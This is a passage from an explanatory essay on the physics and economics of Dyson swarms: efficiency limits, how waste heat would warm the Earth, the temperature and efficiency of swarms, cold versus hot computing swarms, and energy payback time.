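| Best gas-fired power station | 64% | 76% | 1.2 times | The same cycle and gas temperature |
| Best silicon cell | 28.3% | 29.4% | 1.04 times | Silicon as the only absorber |
| Same cell, replaced by any collector | 28.3% | 93.3% | 3.3 times | Surroundings at 300 kelvins |
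| C3 crop over a year | 1% | 4.6% | 4.6 times | Today's plant chemistry |
| AI chip of 2023 | 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule | 2.9 × 10^14 | About 200 times | Irreversible digital logic |

Vinding is right about motors and power stations. Smelting also fits his argument, because it is already fairly close to its Gibbs floor, the least energy that thermodynamics allows for making a material from its natural raw materials. But he overstates this when he says that such technologies have reached "the ceiling of hard physical limits", because a solar panel that is 40 percent efficient could still more than double its output.

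Even where efficiency has nearly stopped rising, total energy use can grow as people build more machines. Humanity's power use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's output. Replacing a typical 20 percent efficient solar panel with a perfect collector would provide only a little over two of those doublings. The other 42 or so would have to come from building more collectors, which efficiency limits do not prevent.

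Vinding does not deny this. He was arguing against the idea that economic growth will suddenly become much faster, and efficiency was only one of his reasons for doubting it. In another essay, he cites Murphy's calculation that energy use growing by 2.3 percent a year would reach the Sun's whole output in about 1,350 years. Limits on efficiency do rule out one source of faster growth. Building more machines could provide another, depending on how quickly they can copy themselves. *The industrial explosion* argues that once machines can do physical work without people, industry could grow very fast, though more slowly than AI improves.

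Efficiency still affects how much a civilisation has to build. A swarm that turned 10 percent of the light into work would need about nine times the area of a perfect one to deliver the same power, and so much more material. It would also have to shed far more waste heat per watt of useful power.

### Arguing from physics to a design

One way to test a claimed limit is to look for a design that would exceed it. In exploratory engineering, people use known physics to work out a detailed, plausible design for something nobody can build yet. The aim is to show that a technology is possible given enough resources, without predicting when it will arrive. Ries's solar engine, which uses a chain of circulators, is a design of this kind for the Landsberg limit.

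Denain and Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, defend the method in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). One of their examples is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one first reached space. His equation gives the speed a rocket gains from its exhaust speed u and its mass before and after burning its fuel:

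Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁)

A good modern engine burning hydrogen with oxygen expels exhaust at about 4.5 kilometres per second. Ignoring gravity and air resistance during the climb, a rocket with such an engine must weigh about 12 times as much full as empty to reach the Earth's escape speed of 11.2 kilometres per second. Gunpowder exhaust leaves at around 1 kilometre per second, so a gunpowder rocket would need a ratio above 70,000. Liquid fuel therefore removed a limit that gunpowder rockets had no realistic way to overcome.

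Their other success is Arthur C. Clarke, the science fiction writer, who proposed placing three satellites above the equator to relay radio, television and telephone signals around almost the whole world. At the right height, a satellite circles the Earth once a day and appears to stay still in the sky. The technology arrived about 19 years after his proposal.

Denain and Ho admit that they selected these examples to make their point, and that a list including every failed attempt might look much worse. We can't infer from two successes how often the method works, but they do show that a calculation can sometimes settle whether a technology is possible decades before anyone can build it. Tsiolkovsky's problem was also unusually simple, because so much depended on one number, the exhaust speed. A Dyson swarm would need mines, factories, launchers and repairs, and a flaw in any of them could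 make the design unworkable.

Some forecasters expect advanced AI to produce Dyson swarms and nearly light-speed spacecraft within a few years. Denain and Ho of Epoch AI find it plausible that AI systems could soon become far better at research than people, but their main complaint is that few people have estimated how hard the technologies they predict, such as Dyson spheres, would be to build. They propose defining one technology precisely, stating how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and then estimating the time or resources the workers would need. They know of only one public example, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's plan for colonising the reachable universe comes close, but it makes no explicit assumptions about AI.

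Exploratory engineering can disprove a claim that a machine is physically impossible by producing a design on paper. It is less good at showing that anyone could afford to build and maintain the machine, because estimates of cost need evidence from real factories and materials.

A different design may get past a claimed limit if it can avoid one of the limit's assumptions. Cannell's limit for the brain assumes irreversible computing, and the only alternative so far is an early prototype. The Landsberg limit assumes little more than the second law of thermodynamics and the temperatures of the Sun and the surroundings, so raising it would require colder surroundings or a hotter star.

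## How much energy can a civilisation use before it overheats its planet?

A civilisation can keep increasing its energy use by building more machines long after efficiency stops improving. But nearly all of that energy ends up as heat, and a planet has to become warmer to radiate more of it to space. If humanity used about 60 times as much power as it does now, the waste heat alone could warm the Earth by around 2 °C.

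### From waste heat to warming

The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, an average of 238 watts per square metre, and radiates almost the same amount back to space. A black surface radiating 238 watts per square metre would be at 255 kelvins, or −18 °C. The ground averages 288 kelvins, or 15 °C, because greenhouse gases let only a share τ of its radiation escape, about 61 percent. The balance is

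absorbed sunlight + waste heat = τσT⁴

If the waste heat equals a fraction f of the absorbed sunlight, and τ stays the same, the temperature rises by

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + f)^(1/4) − 1]

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) uses this energy balance, which leaves out climate feedbacks, the changes that warming itself causes. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. To include such effects, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis, 2025) assumes that each extra watt per square metre warms the surface by about 1 °C, more than three times the warming in the simple formula.

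| Human power use (watts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 × 10^13 (2025) | 0.016% | 0.01 °C | 0.04 °C |
| 1.2 × 10^15 | 1% | 0.7 °C | 2.4 °C |
| 1.2 × 10^16 | 10% | 6.9 °C | about 24 °C |

The last column assumes one degree of warming per watt per square metre, which is uncertain. This implies 3.7 °C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is 3 °C, which would lower the column's figures by about a fifth. The 24 °C figure is also a long extrapolation, and feedbacks could strengthen or weaken in a much hotter climate.

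Waste heat is a minor problem today. Balbi and Lingam put it at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases humans have added. But replacing fossil fuels with another source of heat, such as nuclear power, would not eliminate waste heat.

### Why the energy source matters

Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so all of it adds heat to the planet. A reactor that is 39 percent efficient adds about 2.6 joules of heat for every joule of electricity, including the heat from using the electricity. Solar power beamed down from orbit also adds heat, because the sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth.

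A solar panel on the ground uses sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway. It adds heat only if it absorbs more light than the surface it covers. Suppose a desert reflects 30 percent of sunlight and a panel reflects 10 percent. For every 100 watts of sunlight, the panel absorbs 20 more than the desert would. If it is 20 percent efficient, it also delivers 20 watts of electricity, so it adds one joule of heat per joule of electricity. On darker ground it would add less, and on ground darker than the panel it would slightly cool the planet.

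Balbi and Lingam apply the same reasoning to a whole planet that reflects 30 percent of its sunlight. Perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels would add 0.3 joules of heat per joule of electricity. Covering the Earth with them would yield about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, a K of 1.12, and warm the surface by 27 °C before feedbacks. This calculation assumes that the panels also capture the sunlight that clouds reflect. Clouds account for most of the Earth's reflection, so panels on the ground would collect less light and add less heat.

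For the same warming, perfect solar panels could therefore supply 3.3 times as much power as a source that adds all its energy as heat. Growth in demand of 2.3 percent a year would use up that advantage in 52 years. Wind and hydroelectric power add almost no heat, but Balbi and Lingam say it is an open question whether they could meet the needs of a civilisation that kept growing.

A civilisation could also shade its planet with reflective particles in the air or screens in space. Blocking 1 percent of the sunlight would offset the same amount of waste heat. But even with no sunlight and no greenhouse gases, the Earth's surface at 15 °C can radiate at most 390 watts per square metre, or 2.0 × 10^17 watts in total. That is about 10,000 times humanity's present power use, but only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so a type II civilisation would have to use nearly all of its energy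 somewhere else.

### What steady growth would do

In *Galactic-Scale Energy*, a July 2011 post on his blog Do the Math, Tom Murphy calculated how soon a growing civilisation would reach such limits. Energy use in the United States had grown by about 2.9 percent a year since 1650, but he assumed a slower 2.3 percent for the world, starting from 12 trillion watts. At that rate, energy use grows tenfold each century.

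| Years of growth | What demand would equal |
|---|---|
| 275 | Output of 20 percent efficient panels on all land |
| 345 | Output of perfect panels on all land |
| 400 | Output of perfect panels on land and sea |
| 1,350 | The Sun's whole output |
| 2,450 | The output of every star in the Milky Way |

To calculate the temperature, Murphy assumed that the energy came from a source other than sunlight, such as fusion, and that people used it on the Earth's surface. He also counted all of it as heat. He told a reader on Do the Math that the exceptions, such as light sent into space and energy stored in tall buildings, are small.

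Murphy updated the calculation in 2022, starting from 18 trillion watts. According to UC San Diego's *The Outer Limits*, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years, and demand would match the Sun's output after 1,300. Starting with 50 percent more power would bring each date forward by only 18 years. Using the Sun's whole output on Earth would heat the planet's surface to about 60,000 kelvins, ten times the temperature of the Sun's surface.

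Warming would do serious damage to the Earth long before the oceans boiled. Balbi and Lingam use two warming thresholds. The first is 6 °C, which a modelling study found could cause a global collapse of biodiversity if it happened quickly. The second is 42 °C, at which so much water vapour could reach the upper atmosphere that the planet would gradually lose its oceans to space. The table shows the results of their formula, without feedbacks, for growth in energy use from 18 trillion watts.

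| Growth per year | Years to 6 °C | Years to 42 °C | Years to the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 280 | 370 | 1,330 |
| 1% | 640 | 850 | 3,080 |
| 0.3% | 2,100 | 2,800 | 10,200 |

At 2.3 percent annual growth in energy use, feedbacks would bring the 6 °C threshold about 50 years closer. Starting from energy use in 1800, Balbi and Lingam conclude that growth of about 1 percent a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years.

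One estimate of how much power a civilisation could use before its planet became too hot for liquid water starts with a planet at the cold outer edge of its star's habitable zone. It treats waste heat as extra starlight, which warms the planet until it is as hot as one at the inner edge. It gives a maximum K of 0.85 to 0.9, whatever the type of star.

The K of 0.87 seems to be a slip in the calculation. Starlight at the two edges of the Sun's habitable zone differs by about 900 watts per square metre, which comes to 4.6 × 10^17 watts over the Earth's surface, or a K of 1.17. A K of 0.87 corresponds to a thousandth of that power, enough to warm the Earth by only about 0.3 °C without feedbacks. The paper's formula also gives about 1,350 years of growth at 1 percent a year, rather than the reported figure of less than 1,000. The correction does not change the main conclusion, because a K of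 1.17 still corresponds to nearly a billion times less power than the Sun gives off.

### Slower growth and moving into space

Murphy wanted to show that energy use cannot keep growing at its historical rate indefinitely, and he said in 2022 that the calculation was not a prediction. He called his own assumptions "deeply flawed", and his main objection was that energy use will probably grow more slowly once the population stabilises.

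Growth in energy use has already slowed. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis note in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) that a 1975 projection assumed growth of 7 percent a year, while recent analyses find about 2 percent. Growth may not even be exponential. Gurovich fitted a straight line to six decades of energy data, and if energy use followed that line, it would take about 5,000 years to reach 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Murphy's argument is therefore a sound case against endless exponential growth on one planet, but it is little help in predicting when, or whether, the Earth will overheat.

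Many economists object that an economy can keep growing without using more energy, as people spend more on services and less on things. Murphy replies that even virtual goods need computers and that people will always need food, so energy use can shrink only so far. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run*, which adds the damage from waste heat to an economic model, finds that growth can last only if people do something about the heat. If people can become richer without using more energy, they also have less reason to build a Dyson swarm and become a type II civilisation.

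Moving industry into space would remove the planetary limit. Balbi and Lingam suggest that a civilisation could generate its power there, or on lifeless worlds, and spread its waste heat over a much larger area. If demand kept growing by 2.3 percent a year, within two or three centuries most of the growth would have to happen off Earth.

Exponential growth would have to end even in space. At 2.3 percent a year, demand would grow from the output of one star to that of the whole galaxy in 1,100 years, but light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so a civilisation could not spread fast enough to meet it. This limit applies only after a civilisation has reached type II, so it does not rule out a swarm around the Sun.

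### Would anyone want that much energy?

A civilisation might not need its star's whole output, even if it could use it. At 75 billion joules per person per year, close to today's world average, the Sun could supply 1.6 × 10^23 people, about 20 trillion times the present population. If the population levelled off at 10 billion, each person's share of the Sun's output would be almost 2,000 times what all of humanity uses now.

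Kardashev saw no reason for growth to slow much. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) examined this assumption in *Projections of Earth's technosphere* by describing ten possible futures 1,000 years from now. The technosphere is everything a civilisation has built. The researchers began with a few options each for the economy, politics, society and technology, which gave 5,760 combinations. They ruled out pairs of options that contradict each other, such as rule by one person and an egalitarian society. Anthropic's language model Claude drafted arguments for and against each pair, but the researchers made the final judgements.

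This left 33 combinations, which they reduced to ten scenarios by dropping poor matches and merging similar ones. For each scenario, they worked out how people would meet their basic needs, where they would live and what they would build.

| Scenario | Power use (watts) | Growth per year | Further years to the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deus Ex Machina | 3 × 10^17 | 0.98% | 2,100 |
| Sword of Damocles | 6 × 10^14 | 0.35% | 7,800 |
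| Wild West | 3 × 10^14 | 0.26% | 10,800 |
| Big Brother is Watching | 6 × 10^13 | 0.12% | 24,500 |
| Ouroboros | 6 × 10^13 | Rises and collapses | – |
| Five others | 10^12 to 10^14 | None | – |

The last column extends each growth rate beyond the 1,000 years of the scenarios. Only four of the ten civilisations are still growing steadily, and only Deus Ex Machina grows at nearly the 1 percent a year that Kardashev assumed. In that scenario, sentient artificial intelligences leave the Earth to humans and spread through the solar system. They build parts of a Dyson swarm, but still use less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

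Haqq-Misra and colleagues give the scenarios no probabilities, so these results do not mean that growth has a 40 percent chance of continuing. They also assumed that new uses for energy and better efficiency would cancel out, which fixes energy use at 75 billion joules per person and lets the total grow only if the population does. The scenarios show that a technological civilisation could plausibly stop growing, but they are weak evidence that it would.

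All ten scenarios fall below what Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis call the luminosity limit, the most energy a civilisation could draw from starlight within the region of space it can reach. In every scenario the civilisation expands through space faster than it increases its energy use, so a civilisation can reach the whole solar system without using all of its sunlight. The Deus Ex Machina scenario would need about 300 million times as much energy to reach their figure for type II.

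They also argue that no civilisation living on starlight can quite reach the limit, because converting light into work always loses some energy. But an ideal collector loses only about 7 percent of sunlight, so low demand explains nearly all of the 300-million-fold gap in these scenarios.

Collapses might also interrupt growth. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten scenarios 200 times each, with civilisations that collapse when they run out of resources or suffer a random disaster. In seven scenarios, the civilisation collapsed in every run. In the Deus Ex Machina scenario, it collapsed after 689 years on average, then recovered. That date follows almost directly from the chosen inputs, because a civilisation that starts with 900 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year runs out after about 692 years. The simulations show how collapses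 could delay growth, but not how likely they are.

A civilisation can reach type II even if only some of its people want more energy. In the Out of Eden scenario, people who reject advanced technology restore the Earth to a pristine state, while others expand into space. Energy use stays level in this scenario too, but a similar split could lead to a swarm if one group kept growing for thousands of years and nobody stopped it.

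## How much of a star's output could a swarm put to use?

A swarm of ideal engines at the Earth's distance from the Sun could turn about 93 percent of the light it caught into work. Solar cells made from a single material could convert at most 25 percent there, and collectors on uncoordinated orbits would lose more by shading one another. Even a swarm that delivered 4 percent of the Sun's output would supply more than 700 billion times as much power as humanity uses.

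### The temperature of a swarm

Work done inside a swarm ends up as heat, as it does on a planet. A civilisation also could not store a star's output for long, because in under 1,000 years the Sun gives off enough energy to take Jupiter apart atom by atom and throw the pieces out of the solar system (Wright, 2020). A long-lived swarm must therefore radiate energy as fast as it collects it.

In a 2023 analysis, Wright worked out how hot this would make the collectors. The model treats a complete swarm as a thin sphere of radius R around a star with radius R* and surface temperature T*. Each collector absorbs light on the side facing the star and radiates heat from the other side. If all the work is done inside the swarm, the sphere must radiate everything the star gives off:

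4πR² × σT⁴ = 4πR*² × σT*⁴

Solving for the swarm's temperature gives

T = T*√(R*/R)

A complete swarm at 1 astronomical unit (au), the Earth's average distance from the Sun, would run at 394 kelvins, or about 120 °C. This follows from the Sun's surface temperature of 5,772 kelvins and its radius of 0.00465 au.

The first collectors would be cooler. A lone black panel at 1 au can radiate to cold space from both sides, so it settles at about 331 kelvins. As the swarm fills in, the sunward side of each panel faces more warm panels and less empty sky, and the temperature climbs towards 394 kelvins. Cooling fins would not help a complete swarm, because the fins of neighbouring collectors would mostly radiate at one another. To cool every collector to 300 kelvins, the builders would need a larger sphere, with a radius of 1.7 au and three times the area.

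### How much of the light can become work

The swarm's temperature determines how much waste heat its engines must give off. If the star's power is L, its light brings in entropy of (4/3)L/T* each second. The waste heat also leaves as light, so it too carries a third more entropy than heat passed on by contact. Suppose the engines create no entropy of their own and give off a share f of the power as waste heat. Then

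(4/3) × fL/T = (4/3) × L/T*

The factors of 4/3 cancel, so f is T/T*. The rest of the power is available for work, which gives an efficiency of

η = 1 − T/T* = 1 − √(R*/R)

This limit has the same form as the Carnot limit and is 93.2 percent at 1 au. Like the Landsberg limit, it assumes that circulators or something equivalent stop the collectors from sending light back towards the star.

To represent less perfect machines, Wright replaces the Carnot form with the endoreversible efficiency, 1 − √(T/T*), which is 73.9 percent at 1 au. This is only a rough guide, since the formula strictly applies to heat exchanged by contact. (Some formulas in the paper have a ratio printed upside down, and one worked example contains a stray square root. The figures here come from the corrected formulas.)

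The calculation changes if the work leaves the swarm. A civilisation might beam its power away as radio waves or laser light, or store it by making antimatter. That energy never reaches the radiators, which then have to deal only with the waste heat and so run cooler. The waste heat must still carry away all the entropy that came in, which requires

R²T³ = R*²T*³, or T = T*(R*/R)^(2/3)

At 1 au the radiators would be at 161 kelvins, and the efficiency would rise to 97.2 percent.

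| Distance from the Sun (au) | Temperature with work used inside (K) | Ideal engines, work used inside | Endoreversible engines, work used inside | Ideal engines, work sent away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,245 | 78.4% | 53.6% | 87.1% |
| 0.39 (Mercury) | 630 | 89.1% | 67.0% | 94.8% |
| 1 | 394 | 93.2% | 73.9% | 97.2% |
| 10 | 124 | 97.8% | 85.3% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 39 | 99.3% | 91.7% | 99.9% |

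### Why a bigger swarm gains little

A larger swarm is colder and more efficient, but further gains soon require far more collector area. For work used inside the swarm, ideal engines waste a share √(R*/R) of the light, where R* is the star's radius and R is the swarm's. The swarm's area grows as R², so halving the wasted share takes 16 times as much area. Moving a complete swarm from 1 au to 4 au would raise its efficiency from 93.2 to 96.6 percent, which is less than 4 percent more work from 16 times as many collectors. A swarm at 0.1 au would need only a hundredth of the area of one at 1 au and still deliver 84 percent as much work, if its machines could survive at 1,245 kelvins.

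When the work leaves the swarm, the wasted share falls as the cube root of the radiating area, so halving it takes eight times the area and cutting it to a tenth takes a thousand times. Wright's 2020 paper accordingly says that each extra "nine" of efficiency, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, requires a thousand times as much radiating material. Cutting the waste to a tenth takes 10,000 times the area if the work is used inside the swarm, which is why Wright, Griffith and colleagues (2014) give that larger figure for going from 95 to 99.5 percent in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II*.

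Material would run out long before the efficiency reached 100 percent. A planet with Jupiter's mass could supply a shell several metres thick at 1 au. A shell of the same thickness that reached 99 percent efficiency, with the work used inside it, would need more than twice the mass of the Sun. Wright and colleagues therefore expect swarms to operate at temperatures between 150 and 600 kelvins. At around 300 kelvins, they argue, builders would gain more by improving the machines that use the power than by making the radiators colder.

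A civilisation with only a few collectors has a different problem, because it has far more light than it can catch. It gets the most from each square metre by moving closer to the star, where the light is stronger. The work per square metre is proportional to

(1/R²) × [1 − √(R*/R)]

which peaks at 1.56 times the star's radius. A collector there would be only 20 percent efficient, but the intense light would more than make up for that. It would also be at about 4,600 kelvins, hot enough to melt any known material. In practice, the closest useful distance depends on how much heat the collector can stand. One that could work at 1,000 kelvins could orbit at 0.155 au and, with ideal engines, deliver 37 times as much work per square metre as one in a complete swarm at 1 au.

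*On the possibility of the Dyson spheres observable beyond the infrared spectrum* (2018) examines small, hot spheres of this kind, whose size depends on the melting point of their material. It calculates that, with a material such as graphene, keeping a habitable region inside at about 300 kelvins would take a tiny fraction of the star's power. A hot swarm could still be habitable, but its solar cells and electronics would have to tolerate the heat or sit behind insulation.

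### Collectors in one another's shade

The efficiencies above apply only to light the collectors catch. Catching all of the star's light with the least possible area would require collectors that never pass in front of one another. As their number grew, they would need increasingly elaborate manoeuvres to avoid this.

If the collectors follow unrelated orbits instead, some will always be in shadow. Each small addition to the swarm then catches the same proportion of whatever light still gets through. For a covering fraction τ, the share of starlight caught is

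1 − e^(−τ)

Shading hardly matters in a sparse swarm. With a covering fraction of 0.1, the collectors catch 9.5 percent of the star's light, compared with 10 percent if there were no shading. With a covering fraction of 1, they catch only 63 percent, although the same area could catch all the light if perfectly arranged. Doubling the area raises this to 86 percent, and tripling it to 95 percent. A real swarm with some coordination would fall between these figures and those for a perfect arrangement.

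Shading is another reason to build close to the star. Suppose a civilisation has enough collectors to cover a sphere at 1 au exactly once. On random orbits at that distance, with ideal engines, they would turn 59 percent of the Sun's output into work. At about 0.44 au, the same collectors would have a covering fraction of around five, so almost no light would escape and the yield would rise to 89 percent. The drawback is that the collectors would run at almost 600 kelvins. For swarms of many sizes, Wright finds that the best distance for doing work is typically about 40 percent of the distance at which the same area would form a complete shell.

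A swarm can still absorb light that one of its collectors reflects. In an example in the 2020 paper, a shell absorbs a third of the light that reaches it, reflects a third and lets a third through. It ends up absorbing half of the star's power, because the reflected light either strikes another part of the shell or returns to the star, which becomes slightly hotter and emits the energy again.

### What solar cells could manage

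Solar cells are the obvious collectors for a swarm, but they lose efficiency as they heat up. Heat makes more of the freed electrons fall back, which lowers the voltage. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) calculated how well solar cells would perform around the Sun. According to pv magazine, the best band gap is still about 1.3 electronvolts, but the cells of a complete sphere at 1 au would run at around 400 kelvins and convert at most 25 percent of the light, compared with 31 percent at 300 kelvins.

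Even keeping the cells at 400 kelvins requires a black coating. Bare cells let most infrared light through, so they would radiate heat poorly and get hotter. The coating absorbs and emits across the infrared, so it can radiate the heat away.

Stacking two or more materials would raise the 25 percent ceiling, although heat would lower the limits for stacked cells too.

Keeping the Earth habitable would further limit a swarm. A sphere inside the Earth's orbit would block the planet's sunlight. If the sphere were outside the orbit, sunlight would still reach the Earth, but the sphere's warm inner surface would add infrared radiation from every direction. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports that a complete sphere there would warm the planet by 140 °C.

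Peters therefore suggests a partial swarm at 2.13 au, beyond the orbit of Mars, covering 22 percent of the sphere at that distance. It would generate 1.56 × 10^25 watts, about 4 percent of the Sun's output, and warm the Earth by less than 3 °C. The cells would contain 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon. These figures imply a silicon layer about 0.2 millimetres thick, similar to the wafers in ordinary solar panels, and an average efficiency of 18 or 19 percent.

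Protecting the Earth greatly reduces the power this design can generate. The collectors' total area is almost exactly enough to surround the Sun completely at 1 au, where ideal cells could generate up to 25 percent of its output. Sunlight at 2.13 au is 4.5 times weaker, which accounts for most of the drop from 25 to 4 percent. A civilisation that no longer lived on the Earth, or could shield it, could get up to six times as much power from the same area of cells.

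### Using the same energy more than once

A civilisation could, in principle, do more work each second than the energy its star gives off in that time. When a machine at 1,000 kelvins uses work, the energy becomes heat at 1,000 kelvins, which is still much hotter than space. A second swarm farther out can run engines on that heat, and a third can run on the heat from the second. The swarms can therefore use the same energy several times, at a lower temperature each time, before it escapes into space.

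Wright gives the example of five nested swarms around a star at 6,000 kelvins. With ideal engines, the amounts of work would be as follows:

| Swarm temperature (K) | Work, as a share of the star's output |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 300 | 70% |
| 100 | 67% |
| 30 | 70% |
| 10 | 67% |
| Total | 357% |

An unlimited number of swarms between 1,000 and 10 kelvins would bring the total to about 540 percent of the star's output. Most of this is out of reach for any builder with limited material, because the swarm at 10 kelvins would need about 800,000 times the area of the one at 300 kelvins and would provide slightly less work. The two innermost swarms alone would provide 153 percent, and the outer of the two would be less than 2 au from a star the size of the Sun. Even with endoreversible engines, they would provide 104 percent.

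If the work leaves the system, nested swarms do no better than a single outer swarm, because the outer layers cannot reuse energy that has already left.

### What losses do to the Kardashev number

Because Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale is logarithmic, wasting 90 percent of the energy lowers K by only 0.1.

| Swarm around the Sun | Share of output delivered as work | Power (watts) | K |
|---|---|---|---|
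| No losses at all | 100% | 3.8 × 10^26 | 2.06 |
| Ideal one-material cells at 1 au, no shading | 25% | 9.5 × 10^25 | 2.00 |
| A yield of one-fifth | 20% | 7.6 × 10^25 | 1.99 |
| Ideal one-material cells at 1 au, random orbits, covering fraction of 1 | 16% | 6.0 × 10^25 | 1.98 |
| Peters's partial swarm at 2.13 au | 4% | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.92 |
| A yield of one-hundredth | 1% | 3.8 × 10^24 | 1.86 |

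These values of K count only the work a swarm delivers. Wright and colleagues instead define a civilisation's energy supply as the starlight it intercepts plus whatever it generates from other sources, so the efficiency of its collectors doesn't affect K. By their reckoning, a civilisation that catches 5 percent of a Sun-like star's light and generates as much again by other means has a K of 1.96.

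Yet in the 2023 paper, Wright bases a civilisation's Kardashev rating, K, on the work it extracts from the energy it collects. Humanity has put very roughly 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into orbit. At 20 percent efficiency, their output gives humanity's space technology a K of 0.14. Counting all the sunlight that falls on the panels would raise it to 0.21.

There are good reasons for both methods. Astronomers looking for a swarm's heat measure all the energy it has caught, because that energy comes out as infrared light whether or not the swarm used it. Humanity's K of 0.73 also includes energy that power stations and engines waste. If two-thirds of the supply is wasted, counting only the useful third would lower K to 0.68.

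But Kardashev was classifying transmitters, which need work to run. If light caught were the measure, a swarm of plain black sheets that generated no power would also qualify as type II. Work is therefore the better measure of a swarm's value to its builders, as long as any comparison with humanity counts both in the same way. Oddly, the five nested swarms would then score 2.11, which is more than the star's output allows if each joule counts only once.

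### Should a computing swarm be hot or cold?

Computers have an extra reason to run cold, because the Landauer limit is proportional to temperature. Each bit a computer erases creates at least k ln 2 of entropy. A complete swarm receives (4/3)L/T* of entropy from its star each second and can give off (4/3)L/T. The difference sets the greatest number of bits it can erase per second:

r = (4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

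A swarm at 1 au around the Sun could erase at most about 1.3 × 10^47 bits per second. A colder swarm could erase more, but it would have to be much larger. Far from the star, doubling the rate takes about 16 times the area.

Robert Bradbury, an early writer on the subject, proposed nested computing swarms called Matrioshka brains, after the Russian dolls. Each layer would run on the waste heat of the one inside it. Wright shows that the inner layers add no computation if the computers work at the Landauer limit, because the total amount of computation then depends only on the temperature of the outermost layer. Nesting would help if the computers were less efficient and used the same energy per operation at any temperature.

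Wright concludes that builders short of material should prefer small, hot swarms, because these do the most computing per kilogram. Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026) draw on this work in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, a report on a meeting about vast artificial minds. They suggest swarm temperatures from about 100 kelvins to an upper limit of between 1,000 and 3,000 kelvins, set by the melting point of the building material.

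Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, argues the opposite. A Slysh halo is a sparse swarm of thin computing panels, far enough from the star to stay between about 5 and 28 kelvins, or roughly 100 to 3,000 au from the Sun. It is named after the astronomer V. I. Slysh, who argued in 1985 that efficient swarms would be cold. A joule can erase thirty times as many bits at 10 kelvins as at 300.

A computer near the star could reach such temperatures only with refrigerators, which would use more energy than they saved, whereas the halo is already that cold. Some superconductors, which carry current without resistance, would work without refrigeration beyond about 9 au, and niobium would do so beyond about 900 au. The faint sunlight is not an obstacle in itself, because at any distance a panel at the local temperature needs the same area to collect its power as to radiate it away, so one sheet can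 do both.

Garrett accepts Wright's formulas and argues that hot swarms maximise the rate of computing per unit of mass, while cold ones maximise the total computing per unit of energy. An old civilisation might care more about energy, since it would build its panels once and then benefit from the energy savings for as long as the panels lasted.

Garrett estimates the halo's mass by assuming a film of 5 grams per square metre, which is within the range of present-day solar sails. A halo at 12 kelvins would need about 4 × 10^13 kilograms of film to handle humanity's current power use, a fifth of the mass of Halley's comet. It would need 8 × 10^26 kilograms to handle the Sun's whole output, or 0.4 times the mass of Jupiter. At 300 kelvins, the same film could handle the Sun's output with about 2 × 10^21 kilograms, roughly twice the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. The colder swarm would do about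 25 times as much computing but need 390,000 times the mass.

The case for saving energy is strongest for a civilisation that already uses all of its star's light, and much weaker for the sparse haloes that Garrett mainly describes. A halo that existing surveys might detect around a nearby Sun-like star would catch only about two ten-millionths of the light. Its builders would hardly be short of energy, and they could do almost 16,000 times as much computing by moving the same film inwards until it warmed to 300 kelvins.

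Distance also slows communication. A signal takes about 17 minutes to cross a swarm with a radius of 1 au, but about six days to cross a halo at 12 kelvins. Curtis and colleagues suggest that such delays may affect whether a swarm can act as a single mind more than total power does.

Garrett's other arguments for building far from the star do not depend on scarce energy. Superconducting or quantum computers might be reason enough, and the raw material is already there in comets and other small icy bodies, whose weak gravity means that lifting material off them takes little energy. Garrett also grants that nobody can know in advance whether mass or energy would limit a real civilisation.

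Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković have suggested that a civilisation concerned only with saving energy might do best to lie dormant until the universe was colder, when each joule could erase more bits. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied that the universe already has vast reservoirs that could absorb the entropy from computing, so waiting need not save anything.

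The advantage of running cold also depends on computers getting close to the Landauer limit. If chips used the same energy per operation at any temperature, cooling them from 300 to 10 kelvins would help only by making the engines more efficient. Even with ideal engines, a swarm of such chips would gain about 5 percent.

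## How quickly could energy collectors pay for and reproduce themselves?

In an economy that ran entirely on today's solar panels, the electricity supply would take about 1.6 years to produce as much energy as it took to build. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, published a design in 2026 that would take about ten days. With abundant robot labour, such a system would produce enough energy to double in size about every 16 days. Nobody has built one, and mining and the production of chips and robots would also have to keep up with growth that fast.

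### How payback time limits growth

Energy payback time is how long an energy source must run to produce the energy it took to build. Suppose a panel takes 300 megajoules to make from raw materials and delivers 10 megajoules a day. Its payback time is 30 days. A field of 1,000 such panels delivers 10,000 megajoules a day, enough to make 33 more. If every joule goes into new panels, the field grows by 3.3 percent a day and doubles in about 21 days.

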